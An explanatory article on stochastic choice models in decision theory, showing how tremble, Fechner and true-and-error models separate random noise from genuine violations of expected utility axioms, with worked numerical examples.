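# Telling noise from genuine inconsistency with stochastic choice models

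## Why a test of rationality needs a model of error

A stochastic choice model describes mathematically how someone with stable preferences can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Economists and psychologists developed such models mainly to study choices between gambles (or lotteries), which offer sums of money with stated probabilities. The models are mainly used to test theories of rational choice. These theories rest on axioms, rules that coherent preferences must obey, and an experimenter can look for choices that break them. But when choices vary for no visible reason, some will break an axiom by accident, and the experimenter has to separate these accidents from real violations. The same problem arises with language models because their answers usually depend on a random draw.

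When people face the same pair of lotteries twice within a short period, it is not uncommon for 15 to 30 per cent of their answers to change, according to Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010) in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*. They cite seven studies, the earliest from 1951. In the latest, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1998, 92 people faced 45 pairs of lotteries, each pair twice. In 40 of those pairs, neither lottery was better in every respect, so people had to weigh a larger prize against a better chance of winning. They switched to the other lottery in 676 of the 3,680 repetitions of these pairs (18.4 per cent).

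Changed circumstances cannot explain all of this switching. In some experiments days passed between the two trials, so a person's situation may have changed. But Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, points out that people also switch a good deal when only minutes separate the trials and neither their wealth nor anything else relevant to the decision has changed. Indifference does not look like a full explanation either. Someone who is exactly indifferent and picks at random will switch half the time, so indifference alone would produce a switching rate of 18.4 per cent only if people were exactly indifferent in more than a third of the choices. Some switching may be deliberate, and Agranov, Healy and Nielsen describe a growing literature on people who randomise on purpose. "Error" is the usual word for all of this variation, whatever its source, and it need not mean a mistake.

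### Core theory and stochastic specification

Most theories of choice under risk don't allow a person to choose differently when offered the same lotteries again. Expected utility theory, the best known, assigns a number (a utility) to each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. The chooser always takes the lottery with the higher total. To test such a theory on real data, a researcher has to add a rule that turns it into probabilities of choice. The deterministic theory is now called the core theory and the added rule the stochastic specification, names that Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, credits to Loomes and Sugden.

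The choice probability p(a,b) is the probability that a person picks option a when the options are a and b. An experimenter estimates it from how often the person picks a over several repetitions, and the estimate is rough when there are only a handful. Many researchers infer preference from the choice probability. Wilcox notes that a convention common since the 1950s equates "prefers a to b" with "chooses a at least half the time". This convention holds only under some accounts of error.

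### The axioms under test

Expected utility theory implies each of the axioms that follow. Independence requires that if a person prefers one lottery to another, she should still prefer it after both have been mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. The standard counterexample comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) sets it out. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Yet the two problems differ only in that an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, common to both options in the first problem, has become an 89 per cent chance of nothing. In terms of utilities,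 the choice of the certain million implies

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0),

and the other choice implies the same inequality with its sign reversed. No assignment of utilities satisfies both. (The common ratio effect, which a later section works through, breaks the same axiom.)

Dominance requires that a person never prefer a lottery that is worse in some respect and better in none. Loomes and colleagues give a very plain case: a 50-50 chance of €20 or 5 cents against a 50-50 chance of €20 or nothing. When the comparison is easy to see, people seldom get it wrong. The 1998 experiment included five pairs in which one lottery dominated the other, and people took the worse lottery in only 13 of 920 choices. When it is hard to see, they often do. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision*, recall an earlier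 experiment with this pair:

- $96 with probability 0.85, $90 with probability 0.05, $12 with probability 0.10
- $96 with probability 0.90, $14 with probability 0.05, $12 with probability 0.05

The lower lottery dominates because its chance of paying at least any given sum is never smaller than the upper lottery's and is sometimes larger. More than half of the undergraduates chose the upper lottery.

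Transitivity requires that someone who prefers a to b, and b to c, also prefer a to c. The psychologist Amos Tversky tested it in 1969 with five lotteries, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4. At each step the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Tversky concluded that a significant number of his subjects preferred the larger prize when comparing neighbouring lotteries, because they barely noticed the small difference in probability, but preferred the last lottery to the first, where that difference was large. Other researchers replicated his results, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a continuing controversy over how much support there is for intransitive preference, and a good part of that controversy concerns error.

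### Three meanings of inconsistency

Researchers use the word "inconsistent" for several kinds of finding, some of which are much more serious than others. The mildest is a switch, in which a person offered the same pair of options twice chooses differently the second time. A switch breaks none of the axioms above, because they all concern how preferences over different options, or answers to different problems, fit together. It shows only that the choice probability is between 0 and 1.

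A conflicting pair consists of two single choices, on two different problems, that no one preference allowed by the axiom could have produced. Someone who takes the certain million and then the 10 per cent chance of $5 million has given a conflicting pair. So has someone who picks the sure thing in one common ratio problem and the long shot in its partner. Most of the classic demonstrations against expected utility theory count such pairs. (For transitivity the equivalent is a cycle of three or more choices.)

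A chooser is genuinely inconsistent, as the term is used here, when no coherent preference, combined with the assumed kind of error, could have produced her choice probabilities. The definition has to include an assumption about error. If errors could take any size on any problem, every pattern of choice would be compatible with every axiom, because any violation could be attributed to error. With no error at all, a single switch would refute the core theory, and nearly everyone switches. A useful test has to lie between these extremes, and where it lies depends on the restrictions that the researcher puts on the errors. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, therefore describe restrictions on choice probabilities as identifying restrictions, meaning assumptions without which the data could not settle the question.

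We can't easily avoid such assumptions by asking people whether they meant their choices. Their answers show what they endorse after hearing an argument, but rather little about what produced the first choice or how often they would make it again. Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, observes that subjects who break the axioms often revise their choices when someone points out the conflict, although many well-informed subjects refuse. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, made Allais's choices himself in 1952 and on reflection decided that one of his preferences was an error.

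### Why counting conflicting pairs is not a test

Consider a chooser who obeys independence perfectly and prefers the safer option in both of two related problems. On each problem, independently, she has a 20 per cent chance of picking the option she likes less. She gives a conflicting pair whenever she errs on exactly one of the two:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

An experimenter who tested a hundred such people once each would expect 32 apparent violations of an axiom that all of them obey. Errors can also hide real violations. A chooser whose true preferences break the axiom, and who errs at the same rate, will make a pair of choices that looks coherent 32 per cent of the time.

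The same sum gives the chance that this person switches when she faces the same problem twice. So if the error rate is equal on both problems, someone who obeys the axiom produces conflicting pairs exactly as often as she switches on repetition. Under this simple model, the switching rates of 15 to 30 per cent in the literature correspond to error rates of roughly 8 to 18 per cent, and the experimenter should expect 15 to 30 per cent of pairs to conflict even if nobody violates the axiom.

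Experimenters have long expected some conflicting choices, so many have looked at the direction of the conflict instead. They reason that errors alone would produce the two kinds of conflicting pair about equally often, so a clear imbalance must reflect real preferences. This inference is invalid if people err more on one problem than on the other. Birnbaum and Bahra describe a test of a special case of independence with 124 undergraduates. In one problem, students chose between a safer lottery (10 per cent chances of $44 and of $40) and a riskier one (10 per cent chances of $96 and of $4), both of which paid $2 otherwise. The other problem was identical except that both lotteries paid $100 otherwise. Nineteen students chose the safer lottery both times and 60 chose the riskier one both times. Of the 45 conflicting pairs, 32 went from safer to riskier and 13 from riskier to safer. This difference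 was significant and had been used as evidence against expected utility theory.

Errors alone can reproduce these figures. Suppose 78 per cent of the students truly prefer the riskier lottery in both problems and 22 per cent truly prefer the safer one in both, so that every student obeys the axiom. If the error rate is 34 per cent on the problem with the $2 branch and 7 per cent on the problem with the $100 branch, the expected counts, rounded to whole students, are 19, 60, 32 and 13. The close fit is unsurprising, because the calculation has three adjustable numbers and only three independent counts to match. But it does show that the imbalance alone rules out very little.

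An experimenter can test those error rates by giving students each problem twice. If the rates are right, students should change their answers about 45 per cent of the time on one problem and 13 per cent on the other. Birnbaum and Bahra gave people the same problems repeatedly and found that, even after correcting for random error, most people violated the axiom in the same direction as the 32. Their correction itself relies on a model, which assumes that a person keeps one true preference throughout a block of trials and departs from it only by random error.

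In preference reversal, people choose a safe gamble over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. Most authors had judged the effect real because the opposite reversal is much rarer, and because the gap between the two prices often seemed too large for chance. Braga argues that this informal procedure "amounts to testing a stochastic model without specifying it".

### Three specifications and where they came from

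The idea that a stable quantity can produce variable judgements is older than modern expected utility theory. Gustav Fechner studied noisy judgements of physical magnitudes in 1860. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each item in a comparison produces an impression that fluctuates from moment to moment, and that people choose the item whose impression is stronger at the time. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee brought the problem into economics in 1951, when they set out to measure individual people's utility for money. The noise that they and others found in people's answers prompted research on probabilistic choice, according to *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012). In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed one of the simplest rules for such choice, under which the probability of choosing each option is proportional to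 a positive weight. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a version of random preference based on expected utility in 1963.

Over the following decades, most economists who wanted to explain Allais's findings looked for a better core theory and gave the errors little thought. Economists returned to the problem of error in 1994, when David Harless and Colin Camerer, and separately John Hey and Chris Orme, compared the rival core theories using quite different models of error. Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, added a third approach and showed that one core theory can yield very different hypotheses when combined with different models of error.

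The three specifications are the tremble, the Fechner model and random preference. In a tremble model, the chooser has the same chance in every problem of ignoring her preference and picking at random. In a Fechner model, the probability of choosing an option rises with its utility advantage over the alternative, so errors are frequent when the options are close in utility and rare when they are far apart. In a random preference model, the chooser draws one complete and coherent preference order on each occasion and follows it without error.

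Butler and colleagues call the known violations of expected utility theory "seemingly systematic" because many of them are compatible with the theory under one of these specifications and contradict it under another. In the five-cent lottery example, suppose that someone turns down the extra 5 cents on 30 of 100 occasions. Under a tremble model, she must be picking at random about 60 per cent of the time, and she should do so just as often in every other problem. A Fechner model can easily explain the 30 choices, since 5 cents makes very little difference to utility. A random preference model rules them out, because every preference order she could draw ranks more money above less.

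## The tremble model: a constant chance of a slip

Let w be the tremble probability, the chance on each choice that a person ignores her preference and picks between the two options at random. A random pick lands on the preferred option half the time, so she chooses that option with probability

(1 − w) + w/2 = 1 − w/2.

With w = 0.2, she takes the option she likes better nine times in ten, whether she is choosing between $1 and $1,000 or between two lotteries she can hardly tell apart.

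Papers report the size of the error in two ways that are easy to confuse. Wilcox's *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context* uses w, the chance of a random pick. Carbone and Hey's *Which Error Story is Best?* (1999) uses the chance that the person names the option she likes less, which is e = w/2 when there are two options. A tremble probability of 0.2 is therefore equivalent to an error rate of 0.1. The error rate e reaches its maximum of one half when someone always picks at random. The conversion changes with more options. In Apesteguia and Ballester's *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior* (2020), the random pick is from all the options, so with four of them w = 0.2 gives an error rate of 0.15. Everything below concerns two options and uses e.

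The name "tremble" suggests a hand that shakes and presses the wrong button after the person has chosen correctly. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, thinks this may be misleading, since people can also misread a problem, misremember it or combine the information wrongly. He traces the idea to Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who in 1971 wanted to describe what preference reversals would look like if error alone caused them. They allowed different error rates for choosing and pricing. In 1989 John Conlisk set out a simpler version in which every choice problem has the same error rate.

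Since 1 − e is never below one half, trembles cannot change which option a person chooses more often. Under this model, the majority of her choices therefore reveals her preference, given enough repetitions.

### Comparing theories by the patterns they allow

Researchers usually compared expected utility with its rivals by counting the answers consistent with each theory. In *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, Camerer and Harless (1994) objected that this count ignores any systematic variation among the inconsistent answers. They developed a method that uses all the answers.

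The tremble model starts from the patterns of choice that a theory allows. If each person makes k choices, each between two lotteries, there are 2^k possible patterns, so four problems give 16. If the four problems are related so that the independence axiom requires the same kind of answer in each, expected utility theory allows only two of the 16 patterns, choosing the safer lottery every time or the riskier one every time.

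The method then assumes that everyone truly holds one of the allowed patterns and slips with the same probability e on each problem. A person gives a particular pattern that differs from her true one in d places with probability

e^d × (1 − e)^(k − d).

If e = 0.2 and she truly prefers the safer lottery in all four problems, any given pattern with one riskier answer has a probability of about 0.10, and any given pattern with two, about 0.03. Patterns closer to the theory's prediction therefore count less against it. *An error rate analysis of experimental data testing Nash refinements* (Harless and Camerer, 1995) makes the same point about experiments on games, where some inconsistent observations support a theory more than others do.

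The researcher next finds the error rate, and the share of people holding each allowed pattern, that make the observed answers most probable. That maximum probability is the theory's likelihood. Researchers can pool many small studies by adding up the logarithms of their likelihoods. Finally, the researcher subtracts a penalty for each pattern the theory allows, because a theory that allowed all 16 could fit almost anything.

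Two problems are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that each offers a safer and a riskier lottery, and that independence requires the same answer in both. A share q of people truly prefer the safer lottery both times and everyone else truly prefers the riskier one both times. With e = 0.2, the four patterns have these probabilities:

- safer, then safer: 0.64q + 0.04(1 − q)
- safer, then riskier: 0.16
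- riskier, then safer: 0.16
- riskier, then riskier: 0.04q + 0.64(1 − q)

Here 0.64 is the chance of no slip, 0.04 is the chance of two slips, and 0.16 is the chance of a slip on one particular problem but not the other. The next example has 100 invented people and a rival theory that also lets people truly prefer the safer lottery in the first problem and the riskier one in the second.

| Answers | Invented data | Expected utility, e = 0.2 | Expected utility, best e (0.33) | Rival theory, e = 0.2 |
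|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer, safer | 28 | 34 | 28 | 28 |
| Safer, riskier | 32 | 16 | 22 | 32 |
| Riskier, safer | 12 | 16 | 22 | 12 |
| Riskier, riskier | 28 | 34 | 28 | 28 |
| Log-likelihood | | −141.0 | −137.9 | −133.2 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit. With e at 0.2, expected utility predicts 32 conflicting pairs, and the data contain 44. A higher error rate of 0.33 matches the total but still predicts 22 in each direction. The rival fits perfectly if a third of the people hold each of its three patterns (the invented counts are what that mixture predicts). Its advantage over the best version of expected utility is 4.7 points. Akaike's penalty, a common one, subtracts one point for each extra number a model estimates, which would still leave the rival 3.7 points ahead.

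Camerer and Harless applied the method to 23 data sets with several thousand choices. The result was a menu of theories, which Camerer (1998), in *Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Making*, explains as follows: for any theory off the menu, some equally simple theory fits better. When both lotteries in a pair had the same possible outcomes, the menu contained four theories. From the fewest allowed patterns to the most, they were:

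- expected value, in which people simply maximise the average payment
- expected utility
- prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give probabilities distorted weights
- mixed fanning, in which aversion to risk first rises and then falls as the lotteries on offer improve

When the two options had different possible outcomes, as with a certain million and a gamble that might pay nothing, expected utility was no longer among the theories worth choosing. Someone who valued simplicity enough to prefer it to prospect theory should, by the same reasoning, have chosen expected value, which is even simpler.

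Camerer thought it would take a huge amount of surprising new evidence to reverse these rankings. But he reports that studies fitting theories to one person at a time most often favour expected utility. One possible reason is that pooled data will reject expected utility even if half the population obeys it and the other half distorts probabilities. The rankings also depend on the assumption that everyone slips at the same rate on every problem.

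### What a constant error rate predicts

In the worked example, the two kinds of conflicting pair are equally likely, and this holds for any error rate and any mixture of tastes, provided everyone obeys the axiom. Someone who truly prefers the safer lottery in both problems gives the pair "safer, riskier" by answering the first correctly and slipping on the second, which has probability (1 − e)e. She gives "riskier, safer" by slipping only on the first, which has the same probability, e(1 − e). The two pairs are also equally likely for someone who prefers the riskier lottery in both problems.

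If the tremble model is right, experimenters can treat an imbalance too large for sampling chance as a refutation of the axiom. *Testing for Independence while Allowing for Probabilistic Choice* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2014) shows that this inference depends heavily on the model. An equal split is the correct benchmark when people choose the safer lottery with the same probability in both problems, and some other ways of adding error to expected utility do not imply that they do.

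The tremble model also predicts the same error rate on easy and hard problems. If an experimenter improves one option a little at a time, the probability of choosing it should stay at e until the person's preference changes, and then jump to 1 − e. When problems are repeated, people should switch their choices equally often on every problem.

### Where the error rate varies

The clearest evidence against this prediction comes from choices where one option is obviously better. A constant error rate of about 10 per cent would explain how often people switched between ordinary lotteries in Loomes and Sugden's experiment. It would also produce about 94 mistakes in the 920 choices where one lottery dominated the other, but people made only 13.

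Error rates vary among ordinary gambles too. In Mosteller and Nogee's 1951 experiment, which Loomes and Pogrebna describe, one person could accept or refuse a bet with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a larger sum. The experimenters offered each version 14 times. He never accepted when the prize was 7 cents, accepted more often as it rose, and always accepted at 16 cents. A tremble model would need an error rate near zero to fit his answers at the two ends, but a much larger one to fit the gradual rise between them. The rate may also change over time on a fixed set of problems. In several experiments people drifted towards safer choices as they repeated the task, which Wilcox thinks probably reflects a small fall in the random part of their decisions.

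People also differ from one another, and a pooled analysis has to make assumptions about how. Ballinger and Wilcox tested six restrictions on choice probabilities with data from common ratio problems. Two survived, one for pooled data and one for individuals. None of the restrictions on differences between people survived, although these give the model of pooled data its power. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted a single ranking of lotteries to the combined choices of 87 people and obtained a tremble probability of 0.51, an error rate of about a quarter. A model with one ranking for everyone counts differences in taste as slips.

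Unequal error rates also destroy the equal split, as the example of Birnbaum and Bahra's 124 students showed. If the error rate is e₁ on the first problem and e₂ on the second, the two kinds of conflicting pair differ in probability by

P(safer, riskier) − P(riskier, safer) = (2q − 1)(e₂ − e₁).

The difference is zero only if the error rates are equal or tastes are evenly divided. A method that assumes a single error rate would count such an imbalance as evidence against expected utility and for any theory that allowed the more common pattern. For this reason, Birnbaum (2011) warns in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the equal-error assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about the core theory.

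Some people seem to err at a fairly constant rate. Carbone and Hey fitted nine core theories to each of 80 people, who had answered the same 100 lottery questions on two occasions several days apart. They fitted each theory once with a constant error rate and once with noise added to the difference in value. The constant rate generally fitted better for many people, while the noise fitted better for many others. The computer search may have missed the best constant-error fit, so the comparison may understate how well that model does.

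### Giving each problem its own error rate

An experimenter who gives each problem its own error rate soon has more unknowns than data. Two problems answered once each give only three independent counts. Expected utility with two error rates has three parameters, the two rates and q, so estimating them uses all three counts and leaves none to test the axiom. Birnbaum's true-and-error model, which he and Bahra used, gets the extra data from an experiment that presents every problem twice within a block of trials, with other problems in between. In the model, true preferences stay fixed within the block and errors are independent.

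Suppose that a share p of people truly prefer option b to option a, and that everyone has error rate e on this problem. The two presentations then produce:

- b both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- a both times: (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²
- a first and b second: (1 − p)(1 − e)e + pe(1 − e) = e(1 − e)
- b first and a second: also e(1 − e)

A person therefore answers the repeated problem inconsistently with probability 2e(1 − e). The share p has dropped out, so the switching rate r reveals the error rate before anyone knows what people prefer:

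e = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.

In one of Birnbaum's hypothetical examples, 50 of 100 people choose b twice, 30 choose a twice and 20 switch, ten in each direction. The switching rate of 0.20 implies an error rate of e = 0.11. Overall, 60 per cent of the answers are b, and correcting for errors puts the share of people who truly prefer b at p = 0.63. These estimates require the switching rate as well as the overall share of b answers. If everyone had chosen b with a probability of 0.6 on each occasion, independently, the share would on average have been the same, but 48 people would have switched.

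The model can also be rejected. We estimate two numbers from three independent counts, which leaves one prediction to check, that people switch equally often in both directions. If 25 people had switched from a to b and five from b to a, we would have rejected the model. More problems allow many more checks. Two problems presented twice each give 16 patterns of answers, or 15 independent counts. Fitting expected utility to these counts takes three estimates, the share q and two error rates. Allowing people to hold the two conflicting patterns as true preferences adds only two more, so the experimenter can test whether they are needed.

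Birnbaum also applies the model to a single person tested over many blocks. In that case p is the share of blocks in which she truly prefers b, and her true preference may change from one block to the next. He cites people who reversed their answers on all 20 of 20 problems between two blocks. If each answer were an independent draw with fixed probabilities, that would happen at most about once in a million comparisons of two blocks. (His use of such cases is part of a dispute about transitivity.)

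If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they will switch too rarely and the estimated error rate will be too low. A good fit also does not prove that slips caused the switching. If each answer is an independent draw with a 0.6 chance of b, the model fits perfectly with p = 1 and e = 0.4, and would describe the person as always preferring b and erring 40 per cent of the time. Nor does the model explain why error rates differ between problems, so an experimenter has to repeat every new problem to learn its rate.

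## The Fechner and strict utility models: more errors when options are close

The Fechner model predicts how often a person will err on each problem from the utilities of the two options. If these utilities are u(a) and u(b) (expected utilities, when the options are lotteries), she chooses a with probability

p(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b))/s).

The function F turns the gap in utility into a probability, which rises as the gap grows. F is symmetric, with F(t) + F(−t) = 1, so F(0) = 1/2 and someone with no preference picks each option half the time. The noise scale s determines how large a gap has to be before it has much effect. She almost always takes the better option when s is tiny, and picks each option about half the time when s is huge.

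One can derive this formula by adding a random disturbance to each option's utility and assuming the person picks the option with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and come from the same distribution, the probability of choosing an option depends only on the utility gap. The disturbances may represent noise in the person's perception or calculation, but Wilcox notes that econometricians usually take them to represent influences that the chooser can see and the researcher can't.

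The model explains why Mosteller and Nogee's subject accepted the bet more often as the prize rose. The utility gap went from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the probability of acceptance rose smoothly with it. If F is known, we can also infer the size of the gap relative to the noise from how often someone errs.

### The logistic case and the ratio rule

The most common choice of F is the logistic function, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With this F, a person takes the better option 73 per cent of the time when the gap equals s, 88 per cent when it is 2s and 95 per cent when it is 3s. Substituting the logistic function into the formula and multiplying top and bottom by e^(u(a)/s) gives

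p(a,b) = e^(u(a)/s) / (e^(u(a)/s) + e^(u(b)/s)).

If we write v(a) for e^(u(a)/s), this becomes

p(a,b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)),

which is Luce's rule of choosing in proportion to positive weights. The steps also work in reverse. Given any positive weights, set u(a) = s ln v(a), and the ratio rule turns back into the logistic formula. The two are therefore one model, which decision theorists call strict utility. (Language models turn scores into probabilities with the same formula, known there as softmax.)

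This equivalence depends on how the weights relate to utility. Some researchers use the expected utility itself as the weight, or a power of it, as Charles Holt and Susan Laury did in 2002. The probability then depends on the ratio of the two expected utilities. If these are 10 and 5, using them directly as weights gives a 67 per cent probability of choosing the better lottery. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome leaves all preferences under expected utility theory unchanged, but it lowers this probability to 110/215, or 51 per cent. With exponential weights, the probability does not change. Both versions are called "strict utility", so the models reported under that name in two papers may differ.

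A worse confusion comes from axiomatic work, where "strict" and "strong" swap places. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, distinguishes several grades of Fechner model, and warns readers not to confuse his "strict Fechner" with strict utility. From the least to the most restrictive, the terms are:

| Name | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fechner representation | F never falls as the utility gap grows |
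| Strict Fechner | In addition, any difference in utility, however small, moves the probability away from one half |
| Strong Fechner, or strong utility | F always rises as the gap grows |
| Strict utility, or Luce model | F is the logistic function |

Someone who picks at random whenever the gap is too small to notice fits only the first description. Someone who sometimes errs when the options are close, but never when the gap exceeds a certain size, fits the second but not the third, because F stays at 1 beyond that size. From here on, "Fechner model" means strong utility.

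### Estimating the model one person at a time

In a 1994 study, John Hey and Chris Orme estimated preferences and noise together, separately for each person. As with the tremble model, the researcher looks for the values that make the observed answers most probable, here one person's utilities and noise scale. Multiplying every utility and the noise scale by ten changes no probability, so the researcher can estimate only the ratio of utilities to noise scale and has to fix one of them. With four possible prizes, as in Hey and Orme's design, one can set the worst prize's utility at 0 and the noise scale s at 1, and estimate the other three utilities.

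Estimating the model separately for each person avoids counting differences in taste as errors, and it allows some people to be noisier than others. But each estimate then rests on one person's answers, so the experimenter needs many answers from each person.

In 1995 Hey went further and conjectured that expected utility plus noise could explain the experimental evidence better, and more simply, than the newer core theories, provided that researchers specified the noise properly. One implication of combining expected utility with a Fechner model is easy to derive. Mix lotteries a and b, in the same proportion λ, with a third lottery c. The gap between the two mixtures is λ(u(a) − u(b)), because the contribution of c cancels out. Replacing c with any other lottery therefore should not change the choice probability at all. (Changing λ does change the gap, and with it the probability, which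 matters for the common ratio effect.)

*Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) reports that Loomes and Sugden's 1998 data firmly reject this prediction. The problem could be expected utility, the Fechner model or both. Ryan proposes a narrower test to separate them, using two choices. The first is between a and a mixture of nine parts a and one part b. The second is between b and a mixture of nine parts b and one part a. If utility is linear in probabilities, the utility gap in both choices is a tenth of u(a) − u(b), so a person with Fechnerian noise should choose the better option equally often in each. If people pass this test but fail the broader one, the problem is expected utility, not the Fechner model.

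### What every Fechner model implies

Every Fechner model implies strong stochastic transitivity, whatever the core theory behind u. Suppose that a person chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time. Since F exceeds one half only when the gap is positive, neither u(a) − u(b) nor u(b) − u(c) can be negative. The gap between a and c is their sum:

u(a) − u(c) = (u(a) − u(b)) + (u(b) − u(c)).

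The sum of two nonnegative numbers is at least as large as either number. Because F is increasing, p(a,c) must be at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c), as strong stochastic transitivity requires.

The ratio rule is more exact. If the weights of a, b and c are 6, 3 and 1, the odds are 2 to 1 for a over b (a probability of 67 per cent) and 3 to 1 for b over c (75 per cent). The odds for a over c must then be 6 to 1 (86 per cent). Other Fechner models would require only that this last probability be at least 75 per cent, the larger of the first two.

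The derivation assumes the same noise scale s for every pair, a condition that Wilcox calls the essence of these models. Let the utilities of a, b and c be 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that neighbouring options are easy to compare (s = 0.5) while a and c are hard to compare (s = 4). With a logistic F, the person chooses a over b and b over c 88 per cent of the time, but a over c only 62 per cent of the time. She violates strong stochastic transitivity even though her utilities rank the options consistently. She still satisfies the weak version, because she chooses the option with the higher utility more often whatever the noise scale.

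Ryan, however, constructs choice probabilities that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but that no Fechner model can produce. In his example, a person chooses a over b and c over d with the same probability, 0.56. Under a Fechner model, the utility differences u(a) − u(b) and u(c) − u(d) must then be equal, which implies that u(a) − u(c) = u(b) − u(d). The person should therefore choose a over c as often as b over d, but in the example these probabilities are 0.75 and 0.83.

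When the menu has more than two options, the ratio rule sets the probability of choosing each one equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The odds of choosing a over b are therefore v(a)/v(b), whatever else is on the menu. This is often implausible when a new option closely resembles an old one. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a safe lottery or a risky one, and a second risky lottery is added that differs from the first by a cent. The rule gives each of the three a probability of about one third, so adding the near-copy reduces her chance of choosing the safe lottery from 50 per cent to about 33. She would probably still choose the safe lottery about half the time and divide the rest of her choices between the two risky ones.

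### Dominated options

In the Fechner model, the error rate for a pair of options depends only on the utility gap between them. The model therefore predicts equal error rates for a difficult trade-off and a choice where one option is obviously worse, if the gaps are equal. People actually make fewer errors in the second case.

Suppose that someone's utility for x pounds is x^0.8, and that on 30 per cent of occasions she chooses £8 for certain over a 90 per cent chance of £10. The gamble's expected utility is 5.68 and the utility of £8 is 5.28, a gap of 0.40. With a logistic F, this implies a noise scale of 0.47. If the certain amount is raised to £10, the gap becomes 0.63 in favour of the certain £10, so the model predicts that she will still choose the gamble on 21 per cent of occasions. When Butler and colleagues gave people exactly this choice, hardly anyone took the gamble.

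Most of the undergraduates who faced Birnbaum's disguised lotteries chose the dominated one. If utility rises with money, the dominated lottery has the lower expected utility, so a Fechner model built on expected utility can never predict that people will choose it more than half the time, however noisy their choices are. The model may therefore predict too few errors when dominance is hidden, although it predicts too many when dominance is obvious.

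Butler and colleagues describe one fix for the plain cases, a model by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy. For each pair of options, the benchmark is the best lottery that both options dominate, and each option's surplus is how much better it is than that benchmark. The person then chooses by a ratio rule applied to the two surpluses. If one option dominates the other, the dominated option is itself the benchmark, so its surplus and its probability of being chosen are both zero.

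### Noise that changes with the comparison

Most applied work uses a version of the model in which noise is equally variable for every lottery. Butler and colleagues tested a less restrictive version, the basic Fechner model, in which some lotteries may be noisier than others. A lottery's noise still cannot depend on the alternative it is compared with.

Their test relies on the fact that noise flattens the curve of choice probabilities. If we offer someone a choice between a bet and each of a series of better and better alternatives, her probability of choosing the bet will fall abruptly when there is little noise and gradually when there is a lot. If a long shot is noisier than a safer bet, its curve should therefore be flatter whichever series of alternatives we use.

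The experiment had 138 participants. The long shot was a 25 per cent chance of £40. The safer bet was a 90 per cent chance of £10 for half of the participants and a 65 per cent chance of £10 for the rest. Each person chose between each bet and each of four certain sums, from £4 to £10, and between each bet and each of four lotteries with a 10 to 25 per cent chance of £60. Every choice came up at least three times.

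The long shot had the flatter curve when the bets were compared with certain sums, as if it were the noisier bet, but the safer bets had the flatter curves when compared with the £60 lotteries. A fixed amount of noise for each bet cannot produce both results. A plausible reason is that a safer bet is easy to compare with a certain sum, which it resembles, but has little in common with a small chance of £60.

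These curves pool many people, and differences in their tastes can also flatten a curve. Three repetitions were too few to draw a curve for each person, so Butler and colleagues checked whether each person's choices moved in the same way between weak and strong alternatives. The slopes changed in the same direction as the pooled curves for 101 people and in the opposite direction for 19. A simple calibration of Blavatskyy's model reproduced both parts of the pattern, because his benchmark depends on the two lotteries together.

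### When more risk aversion looks like less

The third failure concerns comparisons between people. Economists often describe a person's attitude to risk with the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r),

where a higher r means more aversion to risk (at r = 1 the function is the logarithm of x). Consider a choice between 50 for sure and an even chance of 100 or 10, with a logistic F and a noise scale of 0.01 for everyone.

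| r | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble | Utility gap in favour of 50 | How often the person takes the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 0.458 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 18.2 | 0.035 | 97% |
| 3 | 14.1 | 0.0023 | 56% |
| 4 | 12.6 | 0.00016 | 50.4% |

At r = 2, for instance, the utility of an amount x is −1/x. The sure 50 has a utility of −0.02, and the gamble's utility is the average of −0.01 and −0.1, which is −0.055. The gap of 0.035 is 3.5 times the noise scale. At r = 3, the gap is less than a quarter of the noise scale. The person with r = 3 values the gamble less than the person with r = 2 does, yet the model predicts she will take it far more often.

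The cause is that the noise is added on the utility scale. Raising r makes the utility curve bend more, but it also shrinks the utility numbers for amounts above 1. Around 50, an extra unit of money adds 0.0004 to utility at r = 2 and 0.000008 at r = 3. Noise of 0.01 is equivalent to about 25 units of money for the person with r = 2 and 1,250 for the person with r = 3. The currency unit also matters. Suppose we count in tens, so that the choice is between 5 for sure and an even chance of 10 or 1, and adjust the noise scale to keep the figure at r = 2 at 97 per cent. The figure at r = 3 then becomes 91 per cent instead of 56.

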